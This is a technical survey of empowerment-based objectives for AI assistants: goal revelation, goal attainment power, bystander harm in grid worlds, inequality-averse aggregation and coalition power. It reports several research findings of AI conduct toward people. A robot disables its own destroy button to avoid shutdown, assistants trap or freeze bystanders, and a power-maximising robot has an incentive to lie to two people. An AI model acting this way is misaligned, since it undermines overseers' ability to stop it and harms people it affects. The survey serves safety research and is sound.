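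Finally, a trajectory can reveal a goal without fulfilling it. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise shows an error light. An observer learns the person's goal unless the light comes on, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits, above the floor of 0.53 bits.

If someone then swaps the wires, anyone who wants tea or coffee gets the other drink or an error. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what each person wanted, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the chance of getting the right drink falls from 90% to zero, and the floor is zero too. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the working machine to the rewired one.

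Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had noticed a similar problem with keyboards. If someone scrambles the keys, each key still types a different character, so the information from keypress to screen can stay the same. They therefore also score an interface on how closely people's commands depend on the situation, because people tend to give more erratic commands through a confusing interface. In data from 540,000 uses of keyboards and eye-gaze controls, the average rank correlation between this score and success at the task was 0.43. The best-scoring interface was also the most successful one in each of five areas. The score is therefore useful for comparing interfaces, but only if confusion shows up in people's behaviour. Goal attainment power, by contrast, drops after a rewiring even if people's commands stay the same.

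The rewired machine is a weaker objection to empowerment than the useless switches. A person who discovers the swap can press the other button and get the right drink 90% of the time. Empowerment is 0.9 bits for both machines, which correctly describes what this person could do. The example matters most for someone who uses the machine once or never discovers the swap.

### When one outcome fulfils several goals

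The floor B requires goals that can't be fulfilled together. Suppose one person wants tea, another wants coffee and a third wants somewhere to sit. If all three go to the same café, they all get what they want, but an observer who sees them arrive learns nothing about who wanted what.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor for overlapping goals. Let p be the share of occasions on which people fulfil the goal they are pursuing, and q the share of all N goals that an average trajectory fulfils, whether or not anyone wanted them. Then

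goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose there are four goals, people achieve the one they want 90% of the time, and an average trajectory fulfils 1.2 of the four. Then q is 1.2/4 = 0.3, and goal revelation is at least 1.15 bits. If q were also 0.9, this lower bound would be zero, because trying to reach a goal would not change the chance of achieving it.

A company could estimate both shares from records of how people use its system, if it knows which goal each person had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest this as a way to monitor how much power users keep, but warn against training a system on the result because that would corrupt the measurement. The monitor should also check that p is greater than q, because a system that always fulfilled one of the three goals a person didn't want would still have a floor of 0.42 bits.

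### How often the measures agree

The counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes. Each outcome is also a goal. The probabilities are random, with all distributions equally likely, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal. The exponent ζ is 1, and there is no penalty for delay.

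On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. The table shows how well the measures agreed in ranking the 50 states of an environment.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Same state ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | – |

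The floor rises with goal attainment power, so the two rank these states in the same order. A correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and goal attainment power order a random pair of states the same way about 79% of the time.

Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest about half the time, compared with 2% for two random picks among 50 states. Their disagreements were usually small, since the state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

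However, these environments favour agreement between the measures. Every outcome is something a person might want, so there are no useless switches, and nobody has rewired anything. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The measures could disagree much more in a realistic setting with many irrelevant details.

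### What the goal-based measure costs

To use goal attainment power, someone has to decide which goals to include. In the locked room, suppose the designer adds each of the eight lamp patterns to the list, alongside being inside and being outside. Connecting the panel now makes nine goals reachable (the eight patterns and being inside), which scores 3.17 bits. Unlocking the door makes only three reachable (inside, outside and the lamps as they are), which scores 1.58 bits, so the helper goes back to connecting the panel.

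Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the score if it splits some goals into many versions or makes others very broad. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead. This avoids an arbitrary list but brings back the original problem, because in the locked room the panel then scores 3 bits and the door 1 bit, as with empowerment. The goal-based measure excludes useless options only if someone has already judged which options are useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximises the measure can exploit the choice of goals.

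The measure also requires a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including goals they may never have had. This helps because the model can allow for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. The table shows what happens as the menu grows, with ζ = 2.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Goal attainment power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
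|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 | 6.64 |

Empowerment keeps rising as options are added because it reflects what a perfect chooser could do. Goal attainment power is highest at 19 options, so a helper that maximises it would not overwhelm the person. But the best number depends heavily on the helper's model of the person. If the helper believes the person is only three times as likely to pick the right option, the best menu has two items. A helper that underestimates someone would therefore take away options they could have used well. A floor calculated from the model also holds for the real person only if the model is accurate.

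The goal-based measure does not make a robot safe by itself either. Heitzig and Potham analyse a simple case in which a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that goal attainment power, goal revelation or empowerment is a safe objective.

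### What remains in favour of empowerment

Computing empowerment requires a sensor, a horizon and a model of what actions do, but not a list of goals or a theory of how people pursue them. Choosing the sensor requires some judgement about what matters, but a much less detailed judgement than listing goals does. For example, a designer can decide that a person's position matters without deciding which places they might want to visit.

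Empowerment has an advantage over goal attainment power when the list of goals is incomplete. If nobody listed opening a window as a goal, a helper could block the window without lowering the person's goal attainment power, but the person's empowerment would fall as long as the sensor registers the window. The failures of goal inference in the grid experiment by Du and colleagues also suggest this advantage, but those assistants tried to identify a single goal, so the experiment doesn't test goal attainment power directly. Heitzig and Potham support their measure with proofs and small worked examples, but have not yet tested it on people.

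The chain of bounds also gives empowerment a more limited use as a warning sign. Suppose a person has four equally likely goals that can't be fulfilled together. If their empowerment is zero, the floor must be zero too, so on average they can reach the goal they want at most 25% of the time, no better than chance. With 1 bit of empowerment, the maximum is about 81%. Low empowerment therefore rules out reliably reaching whichever of the four goals the person wants, though high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can reach any of them.

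## When helping one person takes options from another

Some assistants count a person's options and others count the goals a person can reach, but both consider only the person they help. A hospital robot that assists a nurse shares corridors with patients, visitors and other staff, so an object it moves out of the nurse's way may block one of them.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies the smallest case of this problem, with an assistant, a user it tries to help and one bystander. The paper quotes Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots. He warns that however much a device helps patients, they won't use it regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life much easier.

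Software assistants affect bystanders too. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) includes a case in which an impersonator got an assistant built on a language model to broadcast false claims about another person.

### Measuring what the bystander loses

A bystander's empowerment changes from moment to moment, so Yang and colleagues add it up over time. Let E_B(s) be the bystander's empowerment in state s, and let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later moments count for less. If the assistant follows policy π, the bystander's total is

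J_B(π) = average of Σ γᵗ E_B(sₜ), summed over time steps t.

They compare this total with the one the bystander would have if a reference assistant took the assistant's place:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(assistant).

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive, whether or not anyone intended it.

The experiments measure harm relative to a reference assistant that moves things about at random, rather than relative to having no assistant. If the random assistant often blocks the bystander's path, an assistant that blocks it slightly less often counts as harmless.

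Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects single actions to the total. They call an action a local trade-off if it raises the user's later empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with what the reference assistant would do. The assistant's excess of such actions is

η = Σ d(s) × (chance of a trade-off under the assistant − chance under the reference), summed over states.

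Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, and negative differences count as zero.

The proof splits D_B into the loss from trade-off actions and the effect of the assistant's other actions. The first part is at least δ_B × η. For example, if each trade-off reduces the bystander's later empowerment by at least 0.5 bits and the excess is 4, the trade-offs reduce it by at least 2 bits in total. The bystander then loses overall unless the assistant's other actions make up for that loss.

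This result follows almost directly from the definition of a trade-off, which already includes the bystander's loss. It doesn't predict how often an assistant will find trade-offs worthwhile, which depends on its surroundings and what it can do.

### Four grids and four kinds of blocking

To measure that, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, in some grids after picking up a key. They can't walk through each other, but they can stand on the same goal square, so neither has to lose for the other to win. The assistant has one of four levels of ability:

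- It walks around the grid and can push the boxes next to it.
- It walks around and can both push and pull boxes.
- It has no body and can move any box to a free neighbouring square.
- It can move any box and also freeze the bystander in place for four steps.

The first experiments used one hand-designed grid for each level, in which boxes shut the user in a corner. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four objectives that don't require knowing the user's goal: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance approximation, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice and entropic choice. In all four grids, every objective led the assistant to disempower the bystander.

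In the push-and-pull grid, the assistant shoved a box into a narrow hallway. This freed the user but shut the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective did not reward doing so.

When the assistant could no longer pull, it helped the user less, harmed the bystander about as much, and could not undo some of its moves. Restricting what an assistant can do is a common proposal for limiting side effects, but this restriction did not limit them in this grid.

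The assistant without a body couldn't block anyone itself, but it still disempowered the bystander by rearranging boxes. When it could also freeze the bystander, it did so more and more often during training, although its objective included only the user's empowerment.

Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and the goals in the push-and-pull grid in 110 ways. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including some where the two people had different goals. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. All 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they show that this layout remains dangerous when people want different things, but not how common such layouts are.

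### Four hundred random layouts

A larger study used 400 random layouts on 5 × 5 grids. It tested all four levels of ability with two objectives, the user's empowerment and goal inference. The rate of bystander disempowerment ranged from 27% to 96% across these conditions. Assistants blocked paths, closed off bottlenecks, left someone trapped behind boxes or froze the bystander.

The experimenters told the "goal inference" assistant the user's goal, so its results show what happens when inference works perfectly. An assistant can know exactly what its user wants and still harm a bystander, since neither objective includes the bystander.

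When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the rate was 96% under goal inference and 27% under empowerment. A frozen person's actions have no effect for four steps, so an assistant that often freezes the bystander will almost certainly disempower them. The two objectives give the assistant different reasons to freeze the bystander. If it knows where the user is going, a moving bystander could block the route, and freezing them at a safe distance makes the user more certain to arrive.

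An assistant that maximises empowerment has no particular route to protect, and a motionless bystander may even block some of the user's options. Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment probably further weakens the incentive to freeze the bystander, because it assumes the bystander moves at random rather than towards a square the user needs. The low rate of freezing doesn't guarantee restraint, since the same objective taught an assistant to freeze the bystander in the hand-designed grid.

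The rates also depend on how the program generates layouts. It finds a starting square where boxes can trap the user, puts boxes around it, and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore starts with few options and the bystander with many. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant would have far fewer ways to do harm in an open room with no bottlenecks.

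The method used to estimate empowerment is cruder than the definition. It tries each first action, lets everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and measures how much the first action reveals about where the person ends up. Suppose someone on an endless line can step left, step right or stay. Their two-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but this method gives 0.61 bits because the random second step hides most of the effect of the first.

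The simulations also move the assistant at random, whereas the formal definition uses its actual policy. An assistant whose policy is to keep a hallway blocked therefore gets the same score as one that might clear it by accident. The method can still detect that a person has lost most of their exits, but it may miss losses that matter only to someone who plans several steps ahead.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

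The obvious repair is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, with the objective

E(user) + E(bystander).

The bystander's empowerment now rose in about half of the layouts (52%) and did not change significantly in the rest. Where it rose, it was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. The finding of no change is an average over many layouts, so some bystanders may still have lost a little empowerment.

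After the repair, the bystander earned significantly more reward across the 106 layouts, and the user earned significantly less. In the original push-and-pull grid, both people still did better with the new assistant than with a random one. Whether it was a good assistant depends on whose interests it should serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open.

A plain sum gives the bystander as much weight as the user, which may be more than necessary. Suppose an assistant can do one of three things, with the following results in bits.

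| Action | User | Bystander | Plain sum | User + 0.1 × bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the hallway | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Step aside | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Clear the hallway first | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.45 |

An assistant that considers only the user is indifferent between the first two actions, so it may shut the bystander in for no benefit. Even a tiny weight on the bystander prevents this. An assistant that maximizes the plain sum also takes one bit from the user to give the bystander 1.5 bits. A small weight would therefore prevent needless harm with little loss to the user, but it wouldn't protect a bystander whose loss brings the user a large gain.

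The plain sum becomes less suitable as more people arrive. With 20 bystanders, the user's empowerment is only one of 21 equal terms. The assistant also has to know which actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

### Why the sum is not joint empowerment

Yang and colleagues call their sum "joint empowerment" and credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, who instead use the term for the joint capacity of the whole group. The objective in the grid experiments adds up each person's empowerment, measured as their influence over their own position and calculated as if everyone else moved at random.

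Maximising the two quantities can require different actions. Suppose a helper can either wire a staircase lamp with a switch for each of two people, or give one of them a private lamp whose button works half the time.

| What the helper provides | Summed empowerment | Joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A staircase lamp with two switches | 0 | 1 |
| A private lamp with an unreliable button | 0.32 | 0.32 |

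If each person's partner flips the staircase switch at random, neither person alone can influence whether the lamp changes, so the sum of their individual empowerment favours the unreliable button. Joint empowerment favours the staircase lamp, which the two people control completely if they cooperate. The grid results are therefore evidence about adding up individual scores, and don't show how an assistant would behave if it maximised the joint empowerment of the user and bystander.

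The sum of individual empowerments and the joint empowerment can both rise even when a particular person loses options. In the earlier example, both rose when one robot took another's battery, although the other robot could no longer move.

### Combining many people's power without concentrating it

Welfare economists face a similar problem when they combine many people's incomes into one measure of how well a society is doing. A plain total ignores who has the money. Economists who object to this often adopt the Pigou–Dalton principle, which counts a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement, provided the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two.

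Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply the principle to power. They start from each person's goal attainment power, which is log₂ k bits for someone who can reliably reach any of k goals. If I_h is the power of person h, their aggregate power, in the form that Heitzig and Potham give it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is

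P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h), summed over all people.

The parameter ξ (xi), which is above zero, sets the aversion to inequality. The 2025 paper leaves out the outer logarithm and uses a different transformation, but both versions rank distributions of power at a given moment the same way.

With ξ = 1, 2^(−I) equals 1/k, so each person contributes the reciprocal of the number of goals they can reach, and a smaller total is better. Suppose an assistant can leave two people with either 4 bits and 1 bit (16 goals and two goals) or 2 bits each (four goals each).

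| Outcome | Plain sum | Total of reciprocals | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits and 1 bit | 5 | 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625 | 0.83 |
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 |

P ranks the equal outcome above the unequal one, even though total power is slightly lower in the equal outcome and the plain sum therefore ranks it second. The person with two goals contributes eight times as much to the sum of reciprocals as the person with 16, so the score depends mostly on whoever has least.

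The assistant's choice depends on ξ. At ξ = 0.5, P is 0.06 for the unequal outcome and 0 for the equal one, so the assistant would choose the unequal one. The preference switches at about ξ = 0.69, and at ξ = 2, P is 3 for the equal outcome and 1.98 for the unequal one. Any positive ξ satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, but that principle covers only transfers in which one person gains exactly as many bits as the other loses. Here the poorer person gains 1 bit and the richer one loses 2, so the principle doesn't settle the choice.

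### Where the formula comes from

The 2026 paper derives the formula from a list of conditions, and most of the work falls to four of them:

1. If a person's power is the same in two situations, it shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher. Together with some basic requirements, such as treating everyone alike, this means that P must depend on a sum with one term per person.
2. If all goals take the same extra time to reach, the ranking shouldn't change. Such a delay multiplies every person's chance of reaching each goal by the same discount factor. This subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, which leaves only linear and exponential terms.
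3. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules out linear terms, as well as exponential terms that would favour the powerful.
4. Adding a person with unlimited power shouldn't change the score. Each term must therefore shrink to zero as the person's power grows.

A further condition, which concerns a single person in two unconnected situations, leads to the outer logarithm.

The fourth condition makes P a measure of how much power people lack. Anyone with limited power adds a positive term to the sum, so their arrival lowers P. For two people with 2 bits each, P is 1. Adding a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties like those in welfare economics, over population ethics and who counts as human. A designer would have to settle these before using P to compare futures with different numbers of people.

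### Protecting a person's last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects what they call a person's "last binary choice". Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the reciprocals add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one person drops to 0 bits, that person contributes 1 and the other still contributes more than 0, so the total exceeds 1, which is worse than before, however powerful the other person becomes.

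This protection holds against only one other person. With three people at 1 bit each, the total is 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In general, if everyone starts with 1 bit, gains by k others cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is three others at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. To protect one person against gains by a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

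At such high values, P depends almost entirely on the least powerful person, so an assistant would give up large benefits to everyone else in order to help that person slightly. A low value lets a large group outweigh an individual. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

When people have many options, an assistant has to give fewer in return for each one it takes. At ξ = 1, it may take one option from a person who has 100 if it gives at least two to another person who also has 100. If the other person has 200, it has to give them at least five.

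The papers use the same approach for time. Suppose one person could have 1 bit and the other 2 bits today, then swap tomorrow, or both could have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow. With ξ = 1, the reciprocals add up to 0.75 on both days in the first case, and to 1 and then 0.5 in the second. Another parameter penalises uneven totals over time, so, ignoring any discount for the future, the robot prefers the first case. The long-term score also penalises uncertainty about how much power people will have.

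### When the score still favours inequality or deception

An agent averse to unequal power doesn't always divide resources equally. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot dividing a resource between two people splits it equally if each person's power grows in proportion to their share, or more slowly. Power would plausibly grow this way if the resource were money that people use to pay others to act for them.

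The answer can change if large shares are disproportionately useful. Suppose a share m of the resource gives a person m² bits of power. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, while giving everything to one person leaves that person with 1 bit and the other with 0. At ξ = 1, P is −0.75 for the equal split and −0.58 for the unequal one, so the robot gives everything to one person. It would split the resource equally only if ξ were above about 3.5.

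The score can also reward deception. In another example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to insist on their own way or give in. The table shows each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| What they do | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First insists, second gives way | 1 | 1/3 |
| First gives way, second insists | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both give way | 3/4 | 3/4 |

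If each person knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is that one insists and the other gives way. A robot can do better by falsely convincing each of them that the other will insist, so that both give way. With ξ = 1 and the paper's preferred reliability exponent of 2, this raises P from −3.32 to −1.83. A robot that maximized a plain sum of the two people's power would also have an incentive to tell this lie.

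Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and how they behave. They also note that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance if it does research and only the robot can understand some of the findings. P includes only human power, so this inequality doesn't affect it. The papers also don't examine how much power people have over one another's goals.

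One proposed safeguard is for the robot to choose better actions more often than worse ones, without fully maximising the score, in case the score omits something important. The robot could also treat aggregate power as a limit instead of its objective. It would then help its user in any way that isn't expected to push long-term aggregate power below its current level.

Such a limit suits an assistant with one user and many bystanders, because the assistant doesn't have to work to empower everyone. But a limit on the aggregate still allows some losses to one person if another gains enough. Suppose the user and one bystander can each reach four goals. If the assistant raises the user's number to eight, the bystander's may fall to three without breaching the limit at ξ = 1. A separate limit for each bystander, similar to the baseline that Alamdari and colleagues use, would prevent this, but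 it would also forbid helping the user whenever that reduced any bystander's options.

Heitzig and Potham tested their method in one small experiment. A robot had to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside to let a person through, without knowing where the person wanted to go. It learned to do this in all five training runs. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

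The experiment had only one person. With one person, P is ξ × I, so every value of ξ ranks the states in the same order. The robot's success is evidence for the measure of individual power, but it can't show how the formula would divide power among several people. Disempower-Grid would be a natural place to test that, because it already has a user, a bystander and layouts where their options conflict.

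## How to score a coalition and divide its power among members

Heitzig and Potham's formula starts from one score per person, so it can leave out power that people have only when they act together. Suppose a motion needs two votes out of three. One voter can't pass it if the other two vote no, but any two voters can pass it together. To capture this joint power, we can score every coalition (any nonempty subset of the agents) as if it were one agent. Three agents form seven coalitions, ten form 1,023, and 30 form more than a billion.

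Let v(S) be the score of coalition S, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. Agents outside S also act while S acts, so v(S) depends on what we assume about them, just as an individual's empowerment depends on what we assume about other agents.

### Three scores for a majority vote

Suppose three agents each vote yes or no by flipping a fair coin, and R is the majority's choice. The three votes together determine R, which is equally likely to be yes or no, so they carry 1 bit of information about R.

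If we treat the outsiders' votes as noise, the score is v(S) = I(A_S;R), where A_S is the coalition's votes. Given a single yes vote, the motion passes with probability 3/4, because it fails only if both other votes are no. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so one voter scores 0.19. Two votes determine the result when they agree, which happens half the time, and give no information about it when they don't, so two voters score 0.5.

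If the outsiders' votes are known, the score is v(S) = I(A_S;R|A_outsiders). A single voter decides the result only when the other two disagree, and so scores 0.5 bits on average. If the third voter has voted yes, the motion fails only if the other two both vote no, which has probability 1/4, so that pair scores 0.81 bits.

We can also assume that outsiders vote no by default and that the coalition chooses its own action distribution. One voter then scores 0, because the motion fails whatever that voter does. Two voters can pass the motion or let it fail, so they score 1 bit.

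| Coalition size | Outsiders are noise | Outsiders' votes are known | Outsiders vote no, coalition chooses its distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the clearest example of power that a group has and no member has alone. It differs from the other columns in both the outsiders' behaviour and the coalition's freedom to plan. If outsiders vote at random but the coalition can plan, one voter still scores 0.19, while two who always vote the same way control the result and score 1 bit. For these two, the vote works exactly like the red and green light, where coordination doubled the capacity from 0.5 bits to 1.

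Political scientists measure similar quantities. *Voting power* (2010) distinguishes a voter's "informativeness", the uncertainty about the outcome removed by learning that voter's vote, from the voter's "control", the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everyone else has voted. In this example, informativeness is 0.19 bits and control is 0.5 bits.

### Increasing and decreasing returns

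When outsiders' votes are treated as noise, the first voter to join a coalition adds 0.19 bits, the next adds 0.31 and the last adds 0.5. When outsiders' votes are known, the first adds 0.5 bits, the next 0.31 and the last 0.19. More generally, if the agents act independently and we hold their action probabilities fixed, the noise score has increasing returns to membership, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a coalition if others have joined it first. The known-actions score has decreasing returns under the same conditions.

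The chain rule explains both. When agent i joins S, the noise score rises by I(Aᵢ;R|A_S), which is how much i's action reveals about R to someone who already knows the actions of S. If the agents' actions are independent, this amount never falls as S grows, as in the bound for n agents. For example, a single vote reveals little about the result when the other votes are unknown, but it reveals the result completely when they are known to be tied.

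The chain rule also gives

I(A_S;R|A_outsiders) = I(A_everyone;R) − I(A_outsiders;R).

A coalition's known-actions score is therefore the joint score minus the noise score of its outsiders. For one voter this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and for two it is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Each voter who joins the coalition lowers the outsiders' noise score by less than the one before, so the known-actions score rises by less each time.

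Te Sun Han proved the decreasing returns for multiple-access channels, and Madiman's *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2008) restated the result in terms of coalitions. In a channel, the known-actions score is an upper limit on how much the members of S can send to a receiver that has already decoded everyone else's messages.

Neither pattern has to hold if the agents' actions are correlated. If the three voters form a bloc that follows a single coin flip, any one vote reveals the result. Every coalition then has a noise score of 1 bit, and only the first member adds anything. The pattern can also fail if coalitions choose their own distributions. Against random outsiders, coalitions of one, two and three voters score 0.19, 1 and 1 bits, so the second voter adds the most. Similarly, *To Decode the Interference or To Consider it as Noise* (2007) points out that a channel's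 capacity region for one fixed distribution is a polymatroid, a shape that goes with decreasing returns, but that the region combining all distributions need not be.

Outsiders may also resist the coalition, as in a radio channel that Madiman describes and La and Anantharam studied, where outsiders stop sending their own messages and jam the coalition. Suppose three senders each have a power of 1 and the background noise is 1. One sender can transmit 0.5 bits if the receiver can subtract the other two signals, and 0.21 bits if those signals act as random noise. If the other two jam it together, it can transmit nothing. This kind of score measures what a coalition can do against opposition, but it no longer has decreasing returns.

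### Ten people who can press one button

In the vote with a default of no, the individual scores add up to 0 bits although the group has 1. When agents are redundant, the sum is too high instead. Suppose any of ten people can press a button that sounds an alarm. If the other nine do nothing, each person decides whether the alarm sounds and so scores 1 bit, for a sum of 10. But the alarm either sounds or doesn't, so the joint score is only 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if nine of the ten left.

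The error is much smaller if every score assumes the same behaviour. If each person independently presses the button 6.7% of the time, the alarm sounds half the time and the joint score is 1 bit. The ten noise scores then add up to 0.70 bits, and the ten known-actions scores add up to 1.90 bits.

An alarm with ten buttons and a vault with ten keys both have a joint score of 1 bit, but they distribute power differently. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) call the first arrangement replication and the second separation in *AuthorityLens*, a framework for measuring authority in systems of people and AI agents. They list the minimal sufficient coalitions for each outcome, meaning groups that can bring it about but couldn't if any member left. Sounding the alarm has ten such coalitions of one person each, while opening the vault has a single coalition of all ten people.

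The outcome has to be specified because the same device can let each person bring about one outcome alone while making another depend on everyone. For example, any of the ten people can sound the alarm, but it stays silent only if all ten refrain from sounding it.

### Dividing the score with the Shapley value

A list of 1,023 coalition scores is hard to use, so a designer may prefer one number per agent, chosen so that the numbers add up to the group's score. The standard method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains it as an average over random joining orders. Each agent's share is the average amount by which the score rises when that agent joins:

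φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)], summed over every S that contains i.

Here |S| is the number of agents in S, and n is the number in the whole group. The fraction with factorials is the probability that agent i joins after the other members of S and before everyone outside S.

For example, suppose a payment needs the approval of a manager and at least one of two clerks, and everyone refuses by default. A coalition scores 1 bit if it contains the manager and a clerk, and 0 otherwise. The three people can join in six orders. In the two where the manager joins first, the clerk who joins second raises the score to 1 bit. In the other four, the manager raises it. The manager's share is therefore 4/6, or 0.67 bits, and each clerk's is 1/6, or 0.17 bits.

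In the majority vote, each agent gets one third of a bit under all three assumptions about outsiders, because the agents are interchangeable. The noise and known-actions scores give the same shares even when the agents aren't interchangeable, as long as their behaviour is independent and fixed. This is because an agent's contribution to the noise score in one joining order equals its contribution to the known-actions score in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

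We can check this on the payment example by supposing that all three people approve or refuse by coin flip. The manager's noise score is 0.55 bits and known-actions score is 0.75 bits, but the manager's Shapley share is 0.65 bits whichever score we divide. Each of the two clerks gets 0.15 bits, so the shares add up to the joint information of 0.95 bits.

Under these conditions, the shares of a coalition's members also add up to at least its noise score and at most its known-actions score. Two voters together get 0.67 bits, which is between their noise score of 0.5 and their known-actions score of 0.81. The lower limit holds because, by a theorem of Shapley's that Madiman cites, increasing returns always put the division in the "core", the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it scores by itself.

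The vote has no such division when the default is no. Any two voters control the full bit without the third, so each pair would have to receive at least 1 bit. The three shares would then total at least 1.5 bits, but only 1 is available. The Shapley value gives each pair 0.67 bits, which is less than the 1 bit the pair can control.

### What a share says about responsibility

A Shapley share is an agent's average contribution to coalitions, and it can be positive even if the agent can do nothing alone. The table compares it with Chen and colleagues' measure, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition containing the agent. The first two columns of numbers are in bits and apply when outsiders do nothing.

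| Agent | Score alone | Shapley share | Chen and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten people who can each sound an alarm | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One of ten people who each hold a necessary key | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The manager | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| One of the two clerks | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value doesn't distinguish someone who can act alone from someone who needs nine others. Chen and colleagues' measure does, because it doesn't divide a fixed total. If a second person can also sound the alarm, the first person's score doesn't fall. But being irreplaceable doesn't raise the manager's score on this measure, so neither measure can replace the coalition scores.

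Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that voting researchers made a lasting mistake by treating influence as a prize to share out. In a three-person committee, the Shapley value gives each member one third whether a motion needs a majority or unanimity. But if members vote at random, each one decides the result half the time under majority rule and a quarter of the time under unanimity. This probability is the Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose proposed in a different form in 1946. It equals the single voter's known-actions score in bits, because a deciding vote is worth 1 bit and any other vote is worth 0.

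The division also depends on which coalitions seem plausible. Suppose two of the three voters belong to one party. The Owen value, another index in *Dimensions of Power*, considers only the orders in which these two join a coalition one right after the other. With a default of no, it gives each party member half a bit and the third voter nothing, even though the voting rule is the same for everyone.

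Some researchers nevertheless use the Shapley value to divide blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) bases this on three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's blame, interchangeable agents must get equal shares, and an agent must get a larger share in one scenario than in another if it contributes more to the blame of every group in the first. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

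Anyone who rejects one of the conditions can choose a different rule. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes "average participation", which splits the loss attributed to each set of agents equally among its pivotal members. Its shares don't always add up to the full loss, but it satisfies a participation condition that the Shapley value violates.

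These methods divide blame, whereas a division of empowerment starts from what agents could have done. A voter who opposed a harmful motion has the same one-third of a bit as each of the two who passed it. To judge responsibility, we would also have to know how each person voted, what they knew and what alternatives they had. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions an existing method that includes players' knowledge but assumes a world without chance.

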